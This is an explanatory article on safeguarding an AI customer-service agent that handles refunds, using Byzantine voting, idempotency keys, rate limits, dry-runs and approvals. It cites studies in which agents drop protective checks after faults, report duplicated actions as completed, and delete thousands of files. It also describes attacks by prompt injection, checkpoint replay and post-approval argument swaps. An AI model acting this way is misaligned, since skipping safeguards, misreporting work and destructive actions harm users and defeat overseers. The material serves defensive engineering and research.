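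If the shop's two checkers had correlations like these, together they would miss 1.2 to 2.1 per cent of bad refunds, five to eight times the hoped-for 0.25 per cent. These studies all measured accidental errors, but an attacker can search for an input that fools both checkers. CAISI found families of attacks that carried over from one model to another.

It is better to pair checkers that work in different ways. A model can judge whether a complaint is plausible, while ordinary code compares the purchase date with the 30-day limit. A sentence planted in a ticket may change the model's judgment but not the code's date calculation. Both checks can still fail if they take the date from the same order lookup tool and an attacker has altered it.

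### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many components a system needs if some of them may send false information. It describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. A traitor may tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Engineers now call a component Byzantine if it can behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages like these.

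Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant says he heard "retreat". One of them is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which because he would receive the same messages in either case. With a fourth general, each lieutenant can compare three versions and go with the majority. Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven.

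The bound assumes that every message arrives unaltered and that the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when a message is missing. It also applies only to unsigned messages. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge them, a solution exists for any number of traitors.

Whether a signature is adequate depends on whether the threat is random malfunction or deliberate attack, and Lamport and colleagues treat the two separately. For random malfunction, they suggest treating the message as a number, multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping a fixed number of the final binary digits. A broken processor would produce the right result only by luck. But an attacker who sees the message 3 signed as 15 can work out that the secret is 5, so guarding against "malicious intelligence", as the paper calls it, becomes a cryptography problem.

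Now suppose the shop has four copies of one model vote on each refund, hoping to tolerate one bad vote. The theorem gives the number of voters needed for a given f, but it doesn't keep f at one. The four copies have the same weights and read the same ticket, so a planted line that causes one bad vote will probably cause four, and then f is four. Castro and Liskov designed a working system of this type in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999) and assumed that its machines fail independently. They pointed out that making this assumption hold under attack takes extra steps, such as giving each machine different code, a different operating system, a different administrator and a different administrator password. Even separately written code helps only in part because, according to a 2020 blog review also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, programmers tend to make similar mistakes.

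Voting also can't repair a false input. Lamport and colleagues note that their method only makes the working processors use the same value, which may be meaningless if the device that supplied it is faulty. Four honest voters who rely on the doctored order lookup will all agree to refund a rug that nobody returned. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate sources. The shop could check with the parcel carrier as well as the order database.

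### Honest agents also look for a way round

An agent's mistakes don't always fall at random, although the argument so far has treated them that way. When an agent meets an obstacle, it will often look for another route to its goal, and that route may avoid the check that stopped it.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave seven models 12 kinds of task, each with a protective step: back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. They ran the tasks with no injected faults, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the protective service. They then checked what the agent had done to the files, uploads and databases, and ignored its own account.

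| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | 247 | 9 (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 41 (16.5%) |

In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still finished its task, so checking only the results would have revealed nothing wrong. The gap between the two rows partly reflects how often the runs met a fault, so it isn't purely an effect of targeting. Agents also went ahead without the required protection in 84 of the 251 runs (33.5 per cent) that had no injected fault, which means much of the danger is omission that no obstacle provoked. The models varied widely. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped them from the outset in 25 of 36.

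In a further experiment with four models, Ma and colleagues counted 68 runs in which the agent continued with an unprotected operation after a verification tool had correctly reported that a check had failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

Ma and colleagues present all this as an attack, and their attacker is unusual because he never gives the agent an instruction. He only makes the protective service fail, for instance by using up a request quota that his own program shares with the agent's scanner. The agent then finds the unprotected route by itself. The attacker thus picks the moment for an honest error that could otherwise happen by chance.

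A catch rate measured while everything works may overstate what the shop's check will catch when the delivery records are offline. The manager should also test what happens when the check itself fails, and the runtime should refuse the refund if the check gives no answer. Ma and colleagues tested a gate of this kind, outside the model's control, over 864 scheduled runs. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without the gate, and there were none in the 576 runs with it. As they acknowledge, this result is expected of any gate that every action must pass through, and it doesn't prove that a real system would have no way around the gate.

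But agents finished fewer tasks when the gate only blocked them than when it also pointed them to safe steps that were still available. While the protective service was failing, this guidance raised GPT-4o mini's completed tasks from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33, and DeepSeek Flash's from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. An honest agent that takes a detour is trying to finish a legitimate task, so offering a safe route to the same result can be enough to stop the detour. No safe route can satisfy the fraudster with the two-parcel order, because he wants money the shop doesn't owe him.

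## How do idempotency keys and rate limits contain repeated actions?

An agent can make the right decision and still cost the shop money by carrying it out twice. Suppose a lamp did arrive broken and the runtime requests a 38-dollar refund from the payment provider. The provider returns the money to the customer's card, but the connection drops before the confirmation gets back. The runtime gets a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive 76 dollars, but if it gives up and the request never arrived, she receives nothing.

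An idempotency key makes it safe to retry an action. A rate limit caps how many actions go through in a given time, whatever caused them, so it also limits the repeats that a key misses.

### Why looking before retrying isn't enough

An agent that gets no reply to a payment request can check whether the payment went through before sending another. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents do this in 25,930 episodes with nine models. The agents billed customers, sent emails and deployed software on six simulated services, and Li made chosen requests fail in known ways. When a request succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of episodes, because they checked first.

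The same six models did much worse when the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In 56 per cent of episodes, they checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and both requests took effect. When the network delivered one request twice and the agent saw no error, the request took effect twice in 74 per cent of episodes.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. Suppose a request has either been lost or will take effect after a delay. Until the delay is over, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that finishes its task when the request is lost must at some point send it again, and since it can't tell the cases apart, it will also resend a request that is only delayed. If the delay is long enough, the customer gets two refunds. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With delays of between 40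 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour before retrying still produced duplicates in 16 per cent of episodes.

In 90 per cent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a manager reading the reports would have had no reason to look further. Li injected the faults, so these percentages don't measure how often real services fail in these ways. They may also understate how often agents duplicate actions, because every instruction ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate after slow requests rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

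### How the key works

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a delivery address to 12 Mill Lane is idempotent, while "refund 38 dollars" is not. A key can make the refund behave as if it were. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft for the body that standardises internet protocols, define the key as a unique value that the client generates and the receiver uses to recognise retries of the same request. For the lamp, it works like this:

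1. Before it sends anything, the runtime creates a random key for this refund and saves it with the order number and the amount.
2. The runtime sends the refund request together with the key.
3. The provider enters the key in a table that accepts each key only once and marks it "in progress". This entry serves as a lock.
4. The provider refunds the money and stores its reply next to the key.
5. If a request with the same key arrives later, the provider sends back the stored reply and moves no money.

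When the runtime tries again after the timeout, it therefore gets the confirmation it missed the first time, and the customer has 38 dollars.

The runtime should create the key because the model can't do so reliably. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send*, a blog post for developers on tianpan.co, points out that the model can't see whether a reply went missing, and may repeat a call because the earlier result has dropped out of its context. The post lists four layers that can each retry: the provider's client library, the code around the tool, the runtime and the model. If each layer makes up to three attempts, one refund can turn into 81 requests, but if they all carry the same key, the refund is issued only once.

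Li's experiment supports this. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, and changed nothing else, the agents attached keys in 98 per cent of episodes with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. Agents retried slow requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new one for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old key. When a small program outside the model attached the keys, agents completed 99 per cent of the tasks without a duplicate. Automatic retries without keys cut that rate from 72 to 50 per cent.

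### Expiry, simultaneous calls and crashes

Receivers keep idempotency keys for a limited time. The payment company Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the older version of its interface, and warns in *Idempotent requests* that a key reused after its deletion starts a new request. If the shop's agent stops on Friday evening and retries the lamp refund on Monday with the old key, the customer may get her money twice. In *Advanced error handling*, Stripe therefore tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the first request. Checkout.com, another payment company, also keeps keys for 24 hours by default, but for only 120 seconds in its test environment (*Idempotency*, 2024), so a retry tested there after five minutes will create a duplicate that the live system would have prevented.

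Two copies of a request may also arrive at almost the same moment. If the provider checks for the key and then adds it as a separate step, it may find the key missing both times and pay twice. A table that accepts each key only once prevents this, because the second entry fails. Jena and Dalal's draft has the receiver answer the second copy with a "conflict" error. Stripe advises waiting and trying again with the same key, because a new key could start a second refund. The draft also has the receiver reject a reused key if the request's contents have changed, for example from 38 dollars to 83. Somebody then has to find out which amount is right.

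The hardest case is a crash after the money has moved but before the provider has stored its reply. If the refund is only an entry in the provider's own database, the provider can write the refund and the key in one transaction, so that either both survive or neither does. That transaction can't include actions by an outside system, such as a card network or a mail server. If a card refund is interrupted, the request is still marked "in progress" after the crash, and the provider doesn't know whether the customer has her money. It can ask the card network, or repeat the request if the network also accepts idempotency keys. Stripe tells developers to treat a server error as an unknown outcome, and not to send a new key until they have found out what happened to the original request.

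The shop's side has a similar gap. If the runtime crashes before saving the key, it will create a different one when it restarts, which is why saving comes first in the list above.

Idempotency keys only work if the receiver checks them. Jena and Dalal list Stripe, Adyen, Worldpay and others as users of an idempotency key header, but their draft expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard, so the rules on key expiry and errors differ between providers. Many other tools don't accept keys. For its email tool, the shop could keep its own record of sent messages, but if the system crashed after sending an email and before recording it, the shop would not know whether the email had been sent.

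### Keys that are too broad or too narrow

A key should identify one intended operation. Suppose the shop makes its keys from the order number alone. A customer who ordered two lamps reports on Tuesday morning that one is broken, and that afternoon she reports that the other is broken too. The second refund request has the same key and amount as the first, so the provider returns the morning's confirmation without issuing another refund, and the agent wrongly tells her that her money is on its way.

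Making the key more specific can cause the opposite failure. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it as

key = hash(agent, action, contents, time slot)

where a hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of its inputs changes. Their program reuses the key for its own retry and checks whether the action took effect before it repeats anything. But if the model issues the call again later, the time slot may have changed, and so may the contents. An agent that first gives "lamp broken on arrival" as the reason for a refund and then writes "item arrived damaged" produces two keys for one refund. The formula can also be too broad, since two identical refunds that the shop really owes will share a key if they fall in the same time slot.

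### What agents add to an old problem

When an agent retries a call after a timeout, it writes the call again with the error message in its context, so the wording may change, whereas an ordinary program repeats the request exactly because it runs the same code on the same data. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* recommends deriving the idempotency key from the run identifier, step number and tool name. The refund at step 3 of a given ticket then keeps the same key however the model words the reason.

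This also allows deliberate second attempts. If the agent decides at step 7 to refund the other lamp, the new step gets a new key, even when the two calls are identical. But an agent may also decide on the same refund twice, at two different steps, and because the keys differ, the refunds will count as separate operations. The post suggests comparing each call with recent ones and asking for confirmation when they are very similar, though it describes such a threshold as only a heuristic. For refunds, the shop's rule that total refunds on an order can't exceed what the customer paid works better. If the order contained a single lamp, this rule would stop a double refund without any key.

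Restored checkpoints are more dangerous. Many agent frameworks save the agent's state at intervals so that it can resume after a crash, but restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo payments made since it was saved. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how somebody can exploit this. A user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The model makes up a reference number, which the bank uses to recognise repeated requests, and the transfer goes through. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt, and the service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the model makes up a different reference number, so the bank pays Bob another 500 dollars.

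Zheng and colleagues tried this with the open model Qwen3-32B running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, against a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The experiment was small and the checkpoint was placed exactly where the attack needed it, but the cause is fairly clear. The model made the reference after the checkpoint, so restoring the checkpoint erased it. If the runtime had stored a key outside the agent's saved state, the bank would have recognised the second request as a repeat.

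One-time approvals can be reused in the same way. In another test, an employee got a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, used it, then rewound the agent and used the approval again to delete a different customer's data. This worked both times when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and never when the server kept a list of used approvals. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, found a related fault that occurs without an attacker. When several processes resumed a task that was waiting for a single approval, usually all of them carried out the approved action. Making each process claim the approval in a shared store before acting fixed the fault.

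The problem affects more than one product. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, produced a double payment on LangGraph. Zheng and colleagues collected user reports of repeated or stale effects for all 12 frameworks they surveyed. They propose logging every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. It would return the stored reply if the intention is the same. Otherwise, it would block the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be misled by an attacker's wording.

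### A new operation gets a new key

Bob's trick depends on making an agent repeat itself, so a well-kept idempotency key defeats it, but most attackers don't need repetition. An attacker can plant text in one ticket to request a refund on one order, then do the same in the next ticket for another order. The runtime gives each refund its own key, and the provider pays each one once. The provider can use a key to recognize an operation it has already received, but not to check whether the shop owes the money, so the key doesn't stop a hallucinating agent from refunding the ten-week-old rug. Somebody who has stolen the payment credential can generate their own keys.

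Idempotency keys can also create a small vulnerability. Jena and Dalal warn that if keys are easy to guess, an attacker may send other clients' keys and collect the stored replies. They recommend random keys, which the receiver combines with information about the client that only the receiver has.

### The token bucket and the largest possible loss

The shop can limit refunds that are all different by capping their number. A common method is the token bucket, which holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. Each refund uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, refunds wait. B limits the size of a sudden burst, and r limits the long-run pace.

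At the start of any period of t hours the bucket holds at most B tokens, and during the period it gains at most rt. The number of refunds in that time therefore can't exceed B + rt. If no refund is worth more than V, the loss is at most

V(B + rt)

For the shop, V is the 100-dollar cap on a refund. If the bucket holds 10 tokens and gains 20 an hour, and the manager takes 6 hours to notice a problem and stop the agent, the largest possible loss is 100 × (10 + 20 × 6), or 13,000 dollars. This limit on losses is the same whether the wrong refunds come from a confused agent or a clever attacker, as long as neither can get around the rate limit. That makes it more useful against attackers than a catch rate.

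Only 1,000 of the 13,000 dollars comes from the initial burst. If the manager reacts within an hour, the bound falls to 3,000 dollars. If she still takes six hours but lowers r to 5, it falls to 4,000 dollars, but honest customers will have to wait for their money whenever legitimate refunds stay above five an hour for long.

Limiting the dollars refunded instead of the number of refunds can give a tighter bound on losses. If honest refunds average 40 dollars, a bucket that holds 400 dollars and gains 800 an hour allows the same ordinary business and limits the shop's loss over six hours to 5,200 dollars. A daily spending cap is easier to explain, but if it resets at midnight, an attacker can spend two days' allowance in the minutes around the reset.

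Caps also protect against agents that merely run on. *Token Budgets*, a catalogue published in 2026, collects 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. One can limit the number of steps an agent takes on a task as well. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the largest number of steps that keeps the chance of harm at or below a chosen level ε:

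K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Here e is the chance of harm at each step, and h is the chance that the run ends at that step for any reason, including harm. With e = 0.1%, h = 5% and ε = 1%, the agent may take 13 steps. The formula assumes that e and h stay constant and that e/h is greater than ε. The token bucket does not depend on constant chances, which are a reasonable simplification for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker can choose the step at which harm becomes likely.

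### What breaks the bound

The bound is useful only if V is small and can be estimated. If the shop gave its agent a tool that could delete the order database, a single call could do more damage than 130 refunds. Agents have deleted company databases, including PocketOS's. The harm from an email that discloses a customer's address has no obvious dollar value. The shop needs some other control for such actions, because a single token is enough to allow the harm.

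A fraudster with 50 accounts can take 50 times as much if each customer account has its own bucket and there is no overall one. If the runtime keeps the bucket in its own memory and refills it at every start, five crashes allow another 50 refunds, worth up to 5,000 dollars. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a design that limits how much text an agent's model may process, ties each allowance to the task and stores it permanently, so retries, restarts and changes of identity do not increase it. The same rule would suit refunds. An intruder who controls the runtime can ignore any bucket inside it, as well as the 100-dollar limit.

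Slow fraud is harder to contain. Suppose an alarm alerts the manager to more than ten refunds in an hour. A fraudster who takes one 90-dollar refund every four hours never sets it off, and after 30 days he has 16,200 dollars. The formula still holds, but with t at 720 hours it allows a loss of 1.44 million dollars, which is too high to be a useful limit. A second cap over a longer period would help, and so would comparing claims across customers.

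An attacker may also want to use up the limit. If he gets 20 one-dollar refunds every hour, he keeps the bucket nearly empty and honest customers have to wait, which earns him little but hurts the shop considerably. If the bucket counts attempts as well as completed refunds, he can do this with claims that all fail. The shop probably needs a separate bucket for each customer, so that one account can't hold up the others, and an overall bucket to limit what someone with 50 accounts can take, large enough that a few accounts can't empty it.

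### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

The bound also depends on how fast somebody can react, and software can do a lot of damage before then. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the agent's 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock options went well. The eleventh involved clearing out an old test copy of the files, which contained 614 junctions. These are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the computer, in this case to the live files. volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent had written its own deletion script, and that the script's safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, didn't work on junctions.

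The script deleted 55,550 files, although the developer had wanted to delete only 7,332. It also destroyed the project's version history, so he couldn't restore the files from version control on the same machine.

The evidence for this is thin. The coverage all relies on one developer's since-deleted post, so it doesn't independently confirm his account, and the figure of 103 seconds comes from logs he published himself. The headline of TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* included the word "allegedly", whereas Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports the deletion as fact. The numbers add up and the explanation is technically plausible, so the case is a reasonable illustration of how quickly an agent can delete files, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

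If the figures are right, the script deleted about 540 files a second. Someone watching who took 15 seconds to understand what was happening and stop it would still have lost about 8,000 files. The six hours the shop's manager needs are about 210 times as long as the whole incident.

A limit on tool calls would probably have made no difference, since the runtime could have counted the script as a single call. The limit would have to count deletions, in the file system or in whatever confines the script. A token bucket that held 100 deletions and refilled at 10 a minute would have allowed at most 117 in 103 seconds. But it would also have stretched the legitimate clean-up of 7,332 files to about 12 hours, which few developers would accept. A fixed cap of 7,332 deletions for this one job would have let the clean-up run at full speed. Some live files might still have been deleted, but at least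 40,000 would have survived.

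## What can a dry-run or an approval step catch before an action?

The developer who lost 48,218 working files had wanted to delete 7,332 old ones. If the agent's script had first listed everything it was going to delete, the list would have had 55,550 entries, and he could have stopped the script before it deleted anything.

A dry-run reports what an action would do without doing it. An approval step holds the action until a person, or a program acting for one, agrees to it. The two work best together, because approvers need to know what they are agreeing to.

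### How a dry-run works

Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up servers and databases, splits the job into two commands. "Plan" compares the existing servers with an engineer's written description and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. "Apply" makes the changes. If an engineer meant to rename a server but sees in the plan that Terraform would destroy it, they know to stop before running "apply".

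For the shop's record-editing tool, a dry-run would have four steps:

1. Find the rows that the request matches, using the same query as the real edit.
2. Work out the old and new values for each row.
3. Report the number of rows, any amounts of money and any recipients.
4. Commit nothing. A database can run the edit inside a transaction and then cancel it.

The first step is the easiest to get wrong. The developer's script followed junctions into his live files. If a preview had counted each junction as one ordinary item, the total would have been close to the number he expected, and he would probably have approved the action.

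Rolling back the transaction doesn't undo anything outside the database, so the preview has to disable side effects such as a confirmation email, or leave out the steps that cause them.

A preview by the real system can show the manager how many customers an edit would affect, but an emulated preview can't, because the emulator doesn't have the data in the shop's database. In ToolEmu, a test environment that Ruan and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model simulates the tools and makes up plausible results. This let researchers see how agents behave with dangerous tools without putting a real system at risk.

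### 4,000 rows instead of one

Suppose a customer writes that she has moved to 12 Mill Lane. She gives no customer number, so the agent leaves that field blank in its request to update her address. The tool treats a blank as "no filter", so the request matches every customer the shop has.

| | What the agent meant | What the preview shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rows to change | 1 | 4,000 |
| Field | Delivery address | Delivery address |
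| New value | 12 Mill Lane | 12 Mill Lane |

The runtime can use this preview without a person reading it. It can apply a rule that one ticket may change only one record, refuse the edit and send the agent the row count. The agent can then look up the customer number and try again.

A preview that shows only the number of affected rows won't reveal that the agent has picked the wrong customer. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives the example of a customer who asks for a new address on account 123. Because of a typo in the ticket, the agent updates account 132, and the database reports success. A preview would show one row, as expected. To catch the mistake, the runtime would have to compare the name or email address on the record with the sender of the ticket. AAIF proposes a permission that covers one change to account 123 and expires after use. This works only if the account number comes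 from a more reliable source than the ticket, such as the account the customer is logged in to.

### Tying the approval to the action

An approval does little good if the agent can run something else afterwards. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten agent runtimes and could test eight for this weakness. In four of those eight, the action could still change after a person had approved it.

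Kodathala and colleagues tie the approval to a hash of the call. A gateway on a separate machine first writes the call in a standard form, with full file paths and a fixed order of fields, so that the same call always gives the same hash. It stores the call, shows it to the user, and has the user's phone sign a value that includes the hash. The gateway then runs the stored call. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the hashes don't match and nothing runs. Each approval expires and works only once. They point to a precedent in European payment rules, which require the code a payer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid.

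In the paper's scripted trials, swapping the arguments after approval always worked when the approval covered only the session and never worked when it covered the exact call. The paper describes this result as expected.

A hash of the call isn't quite enough for the shop's database. "Remove the discount from every customer in Leeds" has the same hash on Monday and on Tuesday, although the customers it matches may differ. The hash should therefore cover what the preview found:

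h = hash(operation, matching rows, version of each row, new values)

A row's version is a counter that the database increments whenever the row changes. When the edit runs, the database finds the matching rows again and goes ahead only if the rows and their versions are the same as in the approved plan.

Terraform has a weaker form of this protection. An engineer can save a plan and apply exactly that plan later, and Terraform rejects it if its record of the servers has changed in the meantime. But if a colleague changes a server by hand in the cloud provider's control panel, Terraform's record stays the same and it still accepts the old plan.

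### Changes between the check and the action

Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed. They labelled the tasks by hand, so the 56 are possible openings, not successful attacks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

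Lilienthal and Hong cut the gap from an average of 1.77 seconds to 0.08 by merging the two calls into one. That can't work when a person has to read a preview between the calls. The shop's manager may not answer until after lunch, and by then work on another ticket may have changed the same record. The runtime should check the versions again at the moment of the edit and, if anything has changed, produce a new preview and ask for approval again. For refunds, the shop and the payment provider share no transaction, so the provider has to do the last check, for example by refusing a refund that exceeds what the customer paid.

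### Who writes the preview?

A preview can also expose a payment caused by prompt injection. Suppose the shop lets its agent pay refunds into a bank account when a customer's card has expired, and someone plants a line in a ticket that gives a stranger's account number. The agent asks to send 90 dollars there and describes the payment as "refund to customer for torn rug". If the runtime builds the preview from the call rather than the agent's description, the manager sees the account number and a note from the shop's payment history that the shop has never paid this account.

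Kodathala and colleagues tested whether 15 language models, acting as approvers, caught more attacks when they saw a card made from the actual call instead of only the agent's description. In one example, the agent was asked to send a report to the user's boss and added a hidden copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved this when they saw only the description and refused it when they saw the card. Across all attacks, the catch rate rose from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't show how often a human approver would notice an attack.

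The agent's explanation can mislead an approver even when the facts are shown beside it. In another test, Kodathala and colleagues programmed a simulated approver to believe the agent's text whenever it appeared. With both the explanation and a trusted card shown, attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time, the same rate as without the card. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5 per cent. The result follows from how they built the approver, but it is a good reason to leave the explanation out or collapse it by default.

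To be trusted, a preview also has to come from something the attacker doesn't control. If an attacker has altered an outside supplier's tool, its dry run can report one row before the real run changes 4,000, so the count should come from the database. An intruder who controls the runtime can fake any preview. With the fraudster's assistant, the preview accurately shows 90 dollars, a real customer and a real order, but it doesn't reveal that the photograph of the torn rug is fake.

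Producing a preview can itself have effects. For example, the runtime has to fetch a web page to show what it contains. An attacker can get the agent to request a page on the attacker's server with a customer's home address in the link. The attacker then has the address as soon as the request arrives, even if no one approves the next step. Terraform's plan step carries a similar risk because a configuration can make it run an outside program during planning. The runtime should compute previews from data it already holds and treat any outside request as an action that needs its own permission.

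### When each step looks harmless

An accurate preview of a single action can still fail to show the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor, an approved recipient. The approver needs to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

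Researchers built a recorder that works without relying on the agent's account, and tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
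| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of arranging them better is uncertain, since the interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe.

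The recorder did better when it blocked actions on its own, without a person involved. For one agent, the number of runs with an unsafe effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of safe tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. The agents were small models and the attacks were scripted, so a determined attacker would probably get more attacks past it.

### Do people read what they approve?

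Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove that they have stopped reading the prompts, because a careful reader would also approve 97 per cent if that share of the requests were harmless.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Developers protecting their own files might refuse more often, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic reviewer. But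 low stakes can't explain the fall in refusals, since the stakes stayed the same throughout a session. Fatigue is the most likely reason, although people who get through that many prompts may also be the ones who click fastest.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with the help of an agent that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the manipulation. The warnings that worked best interrupted the task and were quick to verify.

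Approval is less reliable when the prompt doesn't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script does.

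Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to approve each action. Others first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rule writers saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. But they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people asked about every action.

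Yan's comparison is partly skewed, because the rule writers saw only the actions their own rules had sent to them. Some of the "overreach" was also mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and may have wanted. Still, people who refuse 60 per cent of such requests are clearly reading them, so approval prompts can work in a short session about familiar things like money and private messages.

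*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route, and could no longer tell whether the refusals had any effect.

### Automatic approval

The alternative is to have a second model approve the actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that the five commercial agents they tried often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they couldn't inspect and had little control over.

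Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious for a slower second pass to recheck.

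At launch, the reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

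In the later test with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have raised the share of commands blocked by about half a percentage point.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found far worse results. It used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope of the permission wasn't. The reviewer missed 81 per cent of risky actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of these actions were edits to files inside the project, which Anthropic's design lets through without review. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so 81 per cent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. But an agent's honest mistakes are often about scope, and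 a miss rate measured on plainly dangerous commands is a poor guide to how many of those mistakes the reviewer will catch.

Evidence on planted instructions is more encouraging but also limited. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19 per cent succeeded with full access and 5.8 per cent with Codex's automatic reviewer on. None succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09 per cent had succeeded with all permission checks off, so the test could hardly measure how much auto mode's reviewer helped. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and CAISI's tests showed that attacks work much better when adapted to the model they target.

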